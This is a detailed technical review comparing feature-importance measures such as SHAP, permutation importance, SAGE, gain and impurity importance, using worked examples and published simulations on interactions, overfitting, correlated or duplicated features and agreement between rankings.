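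When the classes are very unequal, permutation importance measured by accuracy can be zero for every feature, even those the model uses. This happens, for example, if a screening model for a rare disease gives no patient a probability above 50%, with or without shuffling. Log loss would still distinguish the features, as would SHAP values for the probability.

### Interactions in the model

XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, is the simplest model that consists only of an interaction. If the bits are independent and fair and the model predicts the class perfectly, the expected output is 0.5 until both bits are known. Only the second feature added changes it, by 0.5 up or down. Each feature is added second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is always 0.25 or −0.25, and mean absolute SHAP is 0.25 for both features.

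Shuffling either bit gives it the wrong value half the time, which cuts accuracy from 1 to 0.5, so each bit has a permutation importance of 0.5. The two importances add up to 1, but using both bits improves accuracy by only 0.5 over guessing. The sum is twice as large because permutation importance counts the interaction between the bits once for each bit.

A single tree gives all the impurity importance to whichever of the two features it splits on second. The first split leaves both branches evenly mixed, so it does not reduce Gini impurity. The splits on the other feature then reduce impurity from 0.5 to 0. Chance patterns in the training data may determine which feature comes second. A forest in which half the trees use each order gives both features an importance of 0.25.

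SHAP and permutation importance agree in this example because the interaction involves both features equally. They can disagree when ranking a feature outside the interaction against the features in it. *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* compares permutation importance with its own measure, SFIMP (Shapley feature importance), in a simulation with the outcome *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> plus noise, where the features are independent standard normal variables. SFIMP takes the difference between the model's average loss with every feature shuffled and with none shuffled, and divides it among the features by Shapley's rule. If the loss is 0.5 with all the features shuffled and 0.1 with none shuffled, SFIMP divides 0.4 among them.

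For the models that captured the interaction, permutation importance rated features 1 and 2 about twice as important as feature 3, while SFIMP rated them about 1.5 times as important. These ratios follow from the four terms in the outcome, which each have a variance of 1. In addition to its own term, permutation importance credits each of features 1 and 2 with the whole interaction term, for a total of 2, while SFIMP credits each with half of it, for a total of 1.5.

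Mean absolute SHAP gives a ratio of about 1.01. The local attribution of feature 1 is *x*<sub>1</sub>(1 + *x*<sub>2</sub>/2), so the interaction increases its magnitude when *x*<sub>2</sub> is positive and usually reduces it when *x*<sub>2</sub> is negative. These changes nearly cancel in the average of absolute values. If feature 3 had a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 1, it would rank first by mean absolute SHAP and last by permutation importance (2.88, compared with 4 for each of the others). Mean absolute SHAP gives each feature half the credit for an interaction, but it is not equivalent to SFIMP, which here divides squared effects.

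### Prediction and performance

A feature can change a model's predictions without making them more accurate, for example because the model has overfitted to it. Suppose the outcome is *x*<sub>1</sub> plus noise, but the model has learned the score *x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub>. Both features are independent standard normal variables. With squared error and new data, the measures give:

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
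|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| SFIMP | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 1 | −0.25 |

Mean absolute SHAP gives feature 2 half as much importance as feature 1, because the model relies on it. Shuffling feature 2 does not increase the model's loss, since it replaces one irrelevant value with another. The formula for log loss gives the same result for classifiers, because the covariance between the class and an irrelevant independent feature is zero.

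On the training data, the permutation importance of feature 2 would be 2*b*²*s*², or about 0.5, because a least-squares fit makes the training residuals uncorrelated with every feature in the model. If a feature has a high SHAP score but no permutation importance on held-out data, the model may therefore be overfitting. SHAP values alone would not reveal this, even on held-out data.

SAGE gives feature 2 a negative score because it removes a feature by averaging the model's predictions over that feature's values. Averaging removes the useless variation from the predictions, which reduces the error. Permutation importance and SFIMP leave that variation in. A negative SAGE value can therefore show that a feature makes this model's predictions worse, while a permutation importance of zero shows only that the feature's actual values are no better than random ones.

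For a loss function ℓ, the value of a coalition in SAGE is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(u(\varnothing),y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(u(S),y)\bigr]$$

where *u*(*S*) is, as before, the expected prediction given the features in *S*. The same scores would result from explaining the loss of every case with SHAP and averaging the explanations without taking absolute values. This is slow, so Covert and colleagues sample cases and feature orders together. In their tests, the direct method needed between 100 and 10,000 times fewer runs of the model.

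Covert and colleagues give an example where using true outcomes helps. They trained a model on data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, then shifted the month by one in the test data, as a coding error might. The log loss rose from 0.204 to 0.300, and the month's SAGE value fell sharply. Mean absolute SHAP could easily fail to reveal such an error, because the wrong month can affect a model's predictions as much as the right one.

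SAGE can also describe the data instead of the model, but only under stricter conditions. With log loss, conditional removal and the best possible classifier, *v*(*S*) is the mutual information between the class and the features in *S*, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the class. In practice, SAGE uses marginal removal and an imperfect model, so its values depend more on how the model works.

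### Gain can fall when a feature's effect rises

Gain, the built-in score for boosted trees, has a problem that SHAP and permutation importance do not have. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) demonstrate it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small regression trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and both trees predict perfectly. Model A gives a score of 80 to people with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough.

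A cough clearly matters more in model B. But model A splits on fever first and model B splits on cough first, which affects the built-in scores. With squared error, the exact scores are:

| Measure | A: fever | A: cough | B: fever | B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

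The gain for cough falls from 800 to 625 even though its effect has grown, and fever now ranks above it. Gain also gives the two symptoms different scores in model A, where they have identical roles. The lower split gets more credit here because it completes the interaction, as in the XOR example. Lundberg and colleagues call a measure inconsistent if it can fall when a feature's effect grows, and they conclude that gain and split count are unreliable for global importance.

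The problem comes from using a single order of splits. If we average the gains over trees with both orders, each symptom gets 600 in model A. In model B, fever still gets 600 and cough gets 825. These averages rise with a feature's effect, as they should, and are the Shapley values of the variance that the symptoms explain.

### When impurity importances are Shapley values

Averaging over orders works more generally. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, prove that impurity importances are exactly Shapley values under the following conditions:

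- Each tree chooses the feature for every split at random.
- The features and the class are categorical, and each split has one branch for every value of the feature.
- The trees are fully grown, and there are infinitely many trees and training cases.

A split on feature *i* then comes after a random set of other features, as a player joins a random coalition. With entropy as the impurity measure, a coalition's value is the mutual information between its features and the class. The result also holds for Gini impurity and for variance in regression, if the value function is changed to match. The entropy version gives the same scores as SAGE with log loss, conditional removal and the best possible classifier.

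Ordinary random forests violate the first condition because they compare several features at each split and choose the best. A strong feature can then be used for the early splits and mask the others. The importances still add up to the same total, and an irrelevant feature still gets zero with unlimited data. But two equally informative features may get different scores, and a feature's importance can fall when it becomes more informative.

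Sutera and colleagues give an example of this with two binary features and two different classes to predict, *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub>. Feature 1 carries more information about *Y*<sub>1</sub> than about *Y*<sub>2</sub>, both by itself (0.091 bits versus 0.002) and when feature 2 is already known (0.269 versus 0.243). Its Shapley value for each class is the average of the two figures, 0.180 for *Y*<sub>1</sub> and 0.123 for *Y*<sub>2</sub>. In trees that always choose the best split, its importance is lower for *Y*<sub>1</sub> (0.091) than for *Y*<sub>2</sub> (0.243), because the trees split on it first when predicting *Y*<sub>1</sub> and second when predicting *Y*<sub>2</sub>.

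Most practical forests also use numerical features with two-way splits, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Sutera and colleagues tested how close the measures are on finite data. In one experiment, forests of 1,000 trees identified a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display. Impurity importance and SAGE gave very similar scores when the trees split on randomly chosen features. The scores stayed close when the trees compared more features per split, because both measures then favoured the same two segments. This second result is weaker evidence about the segments themselves, because masking had changed the forests and SAGE explained those same forests.

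Sutera and colleagues also divided impurity importance among individual cases by adding up the changes in impurity along each case's path through the trees. They compared these local scores with TreeSHAP on six datasets, using forests with random splits:

| Dataset | Features | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.84 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.85 |
| Iris | 4 | 0.88 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.89 |
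| Display segments, 200 sampled cases | 7 | 0.99 |
| Display segments, all ten digits | 7 | 1.00 |

The averages are high, but the two sets of scores were uncorrelated in roughly 1–10% of cases, depending on the dataset, possibly because TreeSHAP explained only the predicted class, while impurity depends on all the classes. Random splits are the most favourable setting for agreement, so these figures may not be typical of ordinary random forests.

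### An exact formula for naive Bayes

For naive Bayes classifiers, the built-in score and the Shapley value have almost the same formula. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so its log-odds are a constant plus one term per feature. The term for feature *j* is the weight of evidence, a common built-in score:

$$\mathrm{WoE}_j=w_j\ln\frac{P(x_j\mid Y=1)}{P(x_j\mid Y=0)}$$

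Standard naive Bayes sets every weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> to 1, but some versions learn the weights. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, show that the Shapley value is the weight of evidence minus its average over the data:

$$\phi_j=\mathrm{WoE}_j-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WoE}_j]$$

The value function is written as a conditional expectation, but the formula is the one for marginal removal. Features that are independent within each class are usually correlated in the full data, because each carries information about the class. Conditional removal would account for that correlation.

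Subtracting the average can make a large difference. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a symptom occurs in half of them but in only 1% of healthy people. For a patient without the symptom, the weight of evidence is −0.68, which is fairly strong evidence against the disease. The average over all patients is −0.52, so the Shapley value is only −0.16. Nearly everyone lacks the symptom, so its absence does little to distinguish this patient from the average one. If features are ranked by magnitude, another feature with a weight of evidence of −0.4 and an average of zero would rank below the symptom by weight of evidence but above it by Shapley value.

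Such reversals were uncommon on the ten real datasets that Lemaire and colleagues examined. The average Kendall correlation between the two measures, calculated case by case, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. They suggest that the learned weights, which multiply both scores, explain some of this agreement. They also seem to have ranked signed scores instead of absolute ones. If so, agreement about the direction of each feature's effect would also raise the correlations.

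The exact Shapley values can also be used to check KernelSHAP. Lemaire and colleagues compared global scores from the two methods and found Kendall correlations between 0.71 and 1.00. The lowest was for Twonorm, an artificial dataset with 20 features, many of them about equally important. They applied KernelSHAP to the probability instead of the log-odds, and for Twonorm they used only 200 of the 7,400 rows as background.

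## Experiments in which the important features are known in advance

To find out which importance measure is right about a fitted classifier, researchers need cases where they already know which features matter. They can simulate data using a rule they wrote to generate the classes, or they can use a transparent model, such as a linear model or a small tree, and read the important features from its structure.

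The features a classifier relies on can differ from those that determine the class, because a classifier does not always learn the rule. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained predictions for Monks1, an artificial dataset in which the class is 1 if features 1 and 2 are equal or if feature 5 has the value 1. Boosted trees learned this rule. Naive Bayes learned the role of feature 5 but not the importance of equality between features 1 and 2, and it misclassified the example case. In another test, a support vector machine overfitted to data in which every feature was irrelevant. In each case, the Shapley values reflected what the model had learned, so those for the support vector machine gave importance to irrelevant features.

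### Irrelevant features with many values

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues simulated datasets of 120 cases with five independent features. Feature 1 was continuous, and features 2 to 5 had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no feature was related to the class, so a good measure would score them all alike. In the other, only feature 2 affected the class. They ran each simulation 1,000 times.

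Impurity importance failed both tests. When every feature was irrelevant, the continuous feature and the features with many categories scored highest. These features still scored highest when the probability of the class was 0.3 for one value of feature 2 and 0.7 for the other, and feature 2's score barely rose.

The main cause is that a tree tries every possible split of the candidate features and keeps the best one. A feature with two categories allows only one split, but a feature with *k* unordered categories allows 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> − 1, which is 7 for four categories, 511 for ten and more than half a million for twenty. With so many splits to try, one will probably look good by chance. Impurity importance counts this improvement in full because it is calculated on the same rows that the tree used to find the split. Sampling the rows with replacement makes the problem worse, since repeated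 rows exaggerate chance patterns.

Permutation importance did better. Its average for irrelevant features was close to zero, whatever their number of categories. But the scores of features with many categories varied more from one simulation to the next, because the trees used these features more often and closer to the root. An irrelevant feature could therefore still come first by luck. The table shows how often feature 2 had the highest permutation importance, which would happen 20% of the time by guessing:

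| Probability of the class for the two values of feature 2 | Ordinary random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 19% | 37% |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 41% | 73% |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 93% | 99% |

The corrected forest chooses features with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories, and it samples rows without replacement. With the strongest signal, it misclassified 34% of new cases, compared with 40% for the ordinary forest and a best possible rate of 30%. The bias therefore harms the ordinary forest's predictions as well as its importance scores, because the forest uses the irrelevant features.

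Larger samples do not remove the bias in impurity importance. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) found the same bias with 1,000 cases and trees limited to a depth of five. It warns that an analyst who screens features by impurity importance might discard gender, which has few values, in favor of age.

### The passenger ID test

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, added passenger ID, which should be irrelevant, to the age, sex and class data that a random forest used to predict which Titanic passengers survived. Impurity importance and SHAP both gave the ID a sizeable score, while permutation importance on out-of-bag data did not. Randomly shuffling the IDs before training did not solve the problem, so the scores did not come from hidden information in the numbering.

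Loecher regards the SHAP result as a violation of missingness, one of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, under which a missing feature gets no credit. This seems mistaken, because the forest splits on the ID, so its predictions depend on it. As in the earlier example of an overfitted model, SHAP showed that the model used a feature that, according to permutation importance, did not help it. The test is still a useful warning against reading a high SHAP score as evidence that a feature is related to the outcome.

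Loecher's correction computes SHAP values only for each tree's out-of-bag cases, then multiplies each value by the case's class, 1 or 0, and averages the products instead of the absolute values. Using out-of-bag cases alone is not enough, because averaging absolute values would still turn useless changes in the prediction into importance.

To see why the correction works, suppose that half the passengers survived and that the ID's attribution is always 0.1 or −0.1. On the training data, the forest has memorised who survived, so survivors get 0.1 and the others get −0.1. If each attribution is multiplied by the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death), the products average 0.05. On out-of-bag data, the attributions are unrelated to survival, so the products average zero. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.1 in both cases. The correction removes the ID's spurious score, but the new score measures something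 different, which is whether a feature moves predictions towards the true class. As expected, it therefore agrees better with permutation importance.

Loecher also repeated Strobl and colleagues' simulation with SHAP. Features with many values again scored too high, although SHAP separated the relevant feature from the others better than impurity importance did. A larger test used 1,000 cases and 50 independent features, with 2 values for the first feature, 3 for the second and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten features affected the class. The table gives each measure's AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one:

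| Measure | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 |
| SHAP, training cases only | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| SHAP, all cases | 0.66 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag cases only | 0.73 |
| Impurity importance with out-of-bag correction | 0.78 |
| The same, adjusted for small groups | 0.92 |

Gini impurity is the chance that two randomly drawn training cases in a group belong to different classes. The out-of-bag correction replaces one of the two with an out-of-bag case. If a split on an irrelevant feature happens to produce a group of training cases from a single class, the out-of-bag cases in that group are still mixed, so the feature's importance is zero on average.

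The AUC figures exaggerate the differences between the measures, because all the relevant features have few values and most of the irrelevant ones have many. Ranking the features by number of values alone would give an AUC of 0.06 with the most values first and 0.94 with the fewest first. Impurity importance is therefore hardly better than the first of these rankings, but a measure biased towards features with few values would have beaten every method in the table. A fairer test would choose the relevant features without regard to their number of values, as *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) does.

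Other corrections exist for both kinds of score. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, present a version of impurity importance that does not depend on the number of categories and is almost as fast to compute as the original. In Loecher's test, its AUC was 0.68. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) penalises features with unstable SHAP scores, without needing held-out data. In a simulation much like Strobl and colleagues', this reduced the scores of irrelevant features with many values.

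Global SHAP rankings can also hide local errors. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) describes a simulation with four relevant features and eight irrelevant ones, in which about 15% of the labels were wrong. Mean absolute SHAP for a boosted tree model ranked the relevant features first. But for a case with a median prediction, one irrelevant feature had a larger attribution than one of the relevant features.

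### Correlated features and extrapolation

Shuffling a feature also breaks its links with the other features. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling either one creates pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates.

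Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on a numerical outcome, using the coefficients as a reference. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had coefficients of 1, and features 6 to 10 had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so larger coefficients meant larger effects. Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions to 2,000 cases and computed permutation importance on the training data.

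With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the correct order. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still gave the correct order, but the forests and networks did not. They ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, which had the same coefficient as those two, and often above feature 9, which had a larger one.

In a simpler simulation, the outcome is *x*<sub>1</sub> plus noise, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*<sub>1</sub>. Almost no cases have a low *x*<sub>1</sub> and a high *x*<sub>2</sub>. For those, some of the forest's trees predict the outcome from cases where both features are low, and others from cases where both are high. Shuffling *x*<sub>2</sub> creates many such cases and changes the predictions, so *x*<sub>2</sub> looks important. Neural networks have a different problem in these regions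 with little data, where their predictions vary widely from one training run to the next.

Extrapolation alone does not explain why both correlated features scored too high in the ten-feature test. Suppose that *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are identical fair bits, the outcome equals *x*<sub>1</sub>, and half of a forest's trees use each feature. The forest predicts every real case perfectly. Shuffling either feature changes half the predictions by 0.5, so each has a permutation importance of 0.125 in squared error. If the model used only *x*<sub>1</sub>, the importance of *x*<sub>1</sub> would be 0.5. Extrapolation therefore raises the score of the irrelevant feature but lowers the score of the relevant one. Hooker and Mentch suggest a second cause for their result, which is that two correlated features with similar effects produce a strong joint signal, so the trees split on them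 more often and fit their effects more closely.

Other studies also disagree about whether the bias favors correlated features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that correlated features have an advantage both when the forest chooses splits and when feature values are shuffled. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) cites evidence that forests usually choose uncorrelated features more often. For impurity importance, *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) reports a bias against highly correlated features. In its simulation, all the measures still ranked the relevant features above the irrelevant ones when the signal was fairly strong, but the gap was small for impurity importance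 and TreeSHAP. Because these findings conflict, an analyst cannot correct a ranking just by moving correlated features down.

Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the feature, or replacing its values with ones that are plausible given the other features. These methods avoid extrapolation, but they give correlated features low scores, as the earlier refitting example showed. For linear models, importance is proportional to the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. Features 1 and 2 then score about 0.2, below feature 7's score of 0.5² = 0.25. Their coefficients tie for third largest, but they rank above only the irrelevant feature. Removing both together would show how much the model depends on the information they share.

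The alternatives also take more work. The full title of the later version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), adds that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can predict either the outcome without the feature or the feature itself. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the results back. If the converted features are jointly normal, the artificial cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. They extend the criticism of unrestricted permutation to SHAP, because it also combines values from different cases.

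Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, defends ordinary shuffling by separating three questions: how important a feature is in the population, how well a type of model could do without it, and how much one fitted model relies on it. Dorador argues that ignoring correlation is "not a bug, but a feature" for the third question, because a fixed model cannot learn to replace one feature with another. Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal on similar grounds.

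Dorador is right about the fixed model. In the example with identical bits, half of the trees do use *x*<sub>2</sub>, and an explanation that omitted this would be wrong. But Hooker and Mentch tested whether permutation importance is a reliable guide to the rule behind the data, and Dorador's defense does not show that it is. Even for a fixed model, it is debatable whether predictions for impossible cases should count. They matter to someone testing how the model handles corrupted inputs, but much less to someone who wants to know what it predicts for real applicants.

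### Duplicated features

Catav and colleagues use the rule y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), where the features are independent and each is true half the time. They define the value of a coalition of features as its mutual information with y, which is 0.95 bits for all three features.

Feature f1 is clearly the most important, since y is never true without it. It adds 0.55 bits of information about y if it comes first, 0.66 if it comes second and 0.75 if it comes last. The three positions are equally likely, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. For both f2 and f3, the figures are 0.05, 0.16 and 0.25, which average 0.15.

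Catav and colleagues then add three copies of f1. The Shapley value of f1 falls to 0.15, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 and become the most important features, although the rule has not changed. The same calculation for smaller numbers of copies shows how this happens:

| Versions of f1, including the original | Each version of f1 | f2 and f3 (each) | All versions of f1 together |
|---|---|---|---|
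| 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

The copies divide the credit, as the two identical bits did under conditional removal. Features f2 and f3 gain a little because they are now more likely to come after some version of f1, when they are worth more. If a biologist measured several proteins controlled by the same mechanism, each could look less important as she measured more of them. She could avoid this by adding up the group's scores, since the total for f1 and its copies falls only from 0.65 to 0.59, but she would have to know which features belonged together.

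Catav and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the most it adds to any coalition. This gives 0.75 to f1 and 0.25 each to f2 and f3, however many copies there are. However, the scores no longer divide up a total. Even without copies, they add up to 1.25, although all the features together provide only 0.95 bits.

Permutation importance does not solve the problem either. For a perfect classifier without copies, shuffling f1 lowers accuracy by 0.375, and shuffling f2 or f3 lowers it by 0.125. With four versions of f1, the result depends on how the classifier uses them. If it uses only one, that version has an importance of 0.375 and the other three have zero. If it takes a majority vote of the four, shuffling any one version never changes the outcome, so all four have zero. Mean absolute SHAP with marginal removal also depends on the classifier, and adding the copies would not change it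 if the classifier used only the original f1. The dilution in the table comes from a value function that describes the data.

### Naive Bayes and linear models as references

An explanation of a transparent model can be checked against the model itself, whether or not the model learned the rule. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this with naive Bayes for a single Titanic passenger, the one from the start of the report, by comparing a chart of their method's explanation with a chart of the model's own. They judged the two very similar, allowing for the logarithm in the model's version. This is consistent with Lemaire and colleagues' later formula, in which the Shapley values of the log-odds differ from naive Bayes's own scores only by a constant for each feature.

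For linear models, a match with the coefficients is guaranteed. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, turn SHAP values into a local linear model by dividing each one by the feature's distance from its background value:

$$w_i=\frac{\phi_i}{x_i-\mu_i}$$

Under the formula for linear models given earlier, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> equals the coefficient of feature *i* if the background is the average case. Recovering the coefficients shows that the software works, but not that coefficients are the right measure of importance.

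Amparore and colleagues used linear and logistic models as baselines for their evaluation software, LEAF. They tested SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output near one case. The tests covered six types of classifier and four datasets with 10, 15, 30 and 279 features. LEAF explained each of 100 cases 50 times and checked whether the top features stayed the same. It also changed each case until, according to the explanation, it reached the boundary between the classes, then checked whether the new case was on the classifier's actual boundary.

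In one successful example, a neural network gave a 49-year-old smoker a heart risk score of 0.81. The SHAP explanation implied that changing three features, including a large drop in blood pressure, would lower the score to the 0.5 boundary. With those changes, the network's score was about 0.49.

On the dataset with 10 features, the SHAP recipes worked well for linear and logistic models, moderately well for random forests, and poorly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, neural networks and support vector machines. Good results on transparent models are therefore weak evidence that SHAP works on black boxes. SHAP selected the same features in every run on this dataset, but not on the larger ones, where the software had to sample coalitions.

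### Are a tree's own records a correct answer?

Conditional feature contributions explain a decision tree's prediction by following the case from the root to a leaf and crediting each change in the average outcome to the feature used for that split. In an example that Loecher reproduces, a tree for house prices starts from an average of 22.60. Three splits lower this by 2.64, 5.04 and 1.96, which gives a prediction of about 12.95. Unlike SHAP values, these contributions are calculated using only one order of the features, the order of the splits.

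Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared Shapley values with conditional feature contributions on 164 classification datasets. The local scores from the two methods were very strongly correlated, for both random forests and boosted trees. This is useful because conditional feature contributions take much less computation. But the agreement does not show that either method is right, because, as Loecher and Qi point out, there was no correct answer to compare with, and both methods have the same bias towards features with many values.

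The record can differ between trees that make identical predictions, such as the two AND trees in the discussion of TreeSHAP. For the input (1, 1), the value goes from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1 in the tree that splits on *x*<sub>1</sub> first, so *x*<sub>1</sub> gets 0.4 and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets 0.2. The other tree reverses these scores. At most one record could be correct for the function, and there is no reason to prefer either.

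Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested local explanation methods on 24 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases and two normally distributed features. The class was the XOR of the two features in half of the datasets and the opposite of the first feature (NOT) in the other half. The datasets also varied in the correlation between the features and in the share of flipped labels. For XOR, the researchers set the correct importances at 0.5 each, reasoning that both features are necessary. The three SHAP methods agreed closely with one another but were the furthest from the importances the researchers had set. For XOR, they scored feature 1 too high.

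The expected importances in Ayad and colleagues' XOR experiment may be wrong. Feature 1 has a mean of 0 and feature 2 has a mean of 1, so feature 2 is positive in 84% of cases. If the rule uses the signs of the features, the class depends only on feature 1 in those cases. Mean absolute SHAP values, with marginal removal and independent features, would then be 0.37 for feature 1 and 0.13 for feature 2. The same assumptions imply impurity importances of 0.47 and 0.53 for a single tree, close to the reported 0.44 and 0.56. SHAP's higher value for feature 1 may therefore be correct, since two features can both be necessary for XOR without affecting the predictions equally.

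The models' own importances also varied widely. The table shows impurity importances for features 1 and 2 in four of the datasets without flipped labels:

| Rule | Correlation | Set answer | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.69, 0.31 |
| XOR | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| NOT | 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| NOT | 1 | 1, 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |

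In the last row, the tree and the forest both classify every test case correctly. The tree uses only feature 1, while the forest divides its splits between the two features. In their reference answer, Ayad and colleagues give feature 2 an importance equal to its correlation with feature 1, so a perfect copy counts as much as the original. Conditional removal would also give the two features equal credit. Marginal removal would give feature 2 no credit in the tree and about half the credit in the forest, which correctly describes each model. An explanation method can therefore fail this benchmark because it describes the model instead of the data.

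## Comparisons of rankings on real data, where no correct answer is known

Real datasets don't come with a list of the features that matter, so a researcher who computes SHAP, permutation importance and a built-in score can measure only how well the rankings agree. These measurements are easy to misread because unrelated rankings agree to some extent by chance, and rankings that agree on all the important features can still have a low correlation.

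### How much agreement to expect by chance

If two methods order *n* features at random, Spearman's correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). Their top-*k* lists share *k*²/*n* features on average.

| Features | Standard deviation of the correlation | Chance of a correlation of 0.5 or more | Average number shared in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 22.5% | 1.8 |
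| 10 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 1% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.01% | 0.18 |

When two methods rank 10 features, a correlation of 0.5 between the rankings is weak evidence that they agree more than they would by chance. Having two of the top three features in common is even weaker evidence, because two random rankings overlap at least that much 18% of the time.

Beating chance is also a low bar. Many models barely use some of their features, and almost any measure will put those last. Suppose that two methods sort the features into the same groups, from most to least important, but order the features within each group at random. If group *g* has *m*<sub>*g*</sub> features, the expected correlation is

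$$1-\frac{\sum_g m_g(m_g^2-1)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two methods agree only on which five of ten features matter more, and order the features within each group of five independently at random, the expected Spearman correlation between their rankings is still 0.76.

The same formula shows how one dominant feature, or many negligible ones, can distort the correlation. If two methods agree on the top feature out of ten and order the other nine at random, the expected correlation is 0.27 instead of zero. If they agree on the order of the three important features and then order 27 negligible ones at random, the expected correlation is again 0.27, even though they agree about everything that matters.

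Correlating the scores instead of the ranks gives a dominant feature much more weight. Suppose two methods both give feature 1 a score of 60. The first method gives the remaining nine features scores of 1 to 9, and the second gives them the same scores in reverse order. Pearson's correlation is 0.96, but Spearman's is −0.45.

### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if their top features differed (84%), if a feature's effect had a different sign (76%) or if the top features came in a different order (72%). All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable across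 methods.

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between local explanations from KernelSHAP, LIME and four methods based on gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each input). They did not test permutation or built-in importance. Their measures included feature agreement (the same as top-*k* overlap), rank agreement (the share of the top *k* places where both lists have the same feature) and pairwise rank agreement (the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both lists).

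One of their models was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. Feature agreement for the top five features and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. Chance probably explains much of this difference. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Random rankings average 0.71 for feature agreement and 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement, but only 0.14 for rank agreement.

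Chance levels also affect comparisons between datasets. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the larger number of features may be the reason, and the chance level does fall from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on German Credit.

But much of the disagreement was real. On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Sampling too few coalitions cannot be the cause, because KernelSHAP used all 128. KernelSHAP's agreement with other methods also varied between classifiers. Its correlations with them were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 on a news classifier with words as features, but its correlation with LIME was 0.90 on an image classifier with segments of the picture as features.

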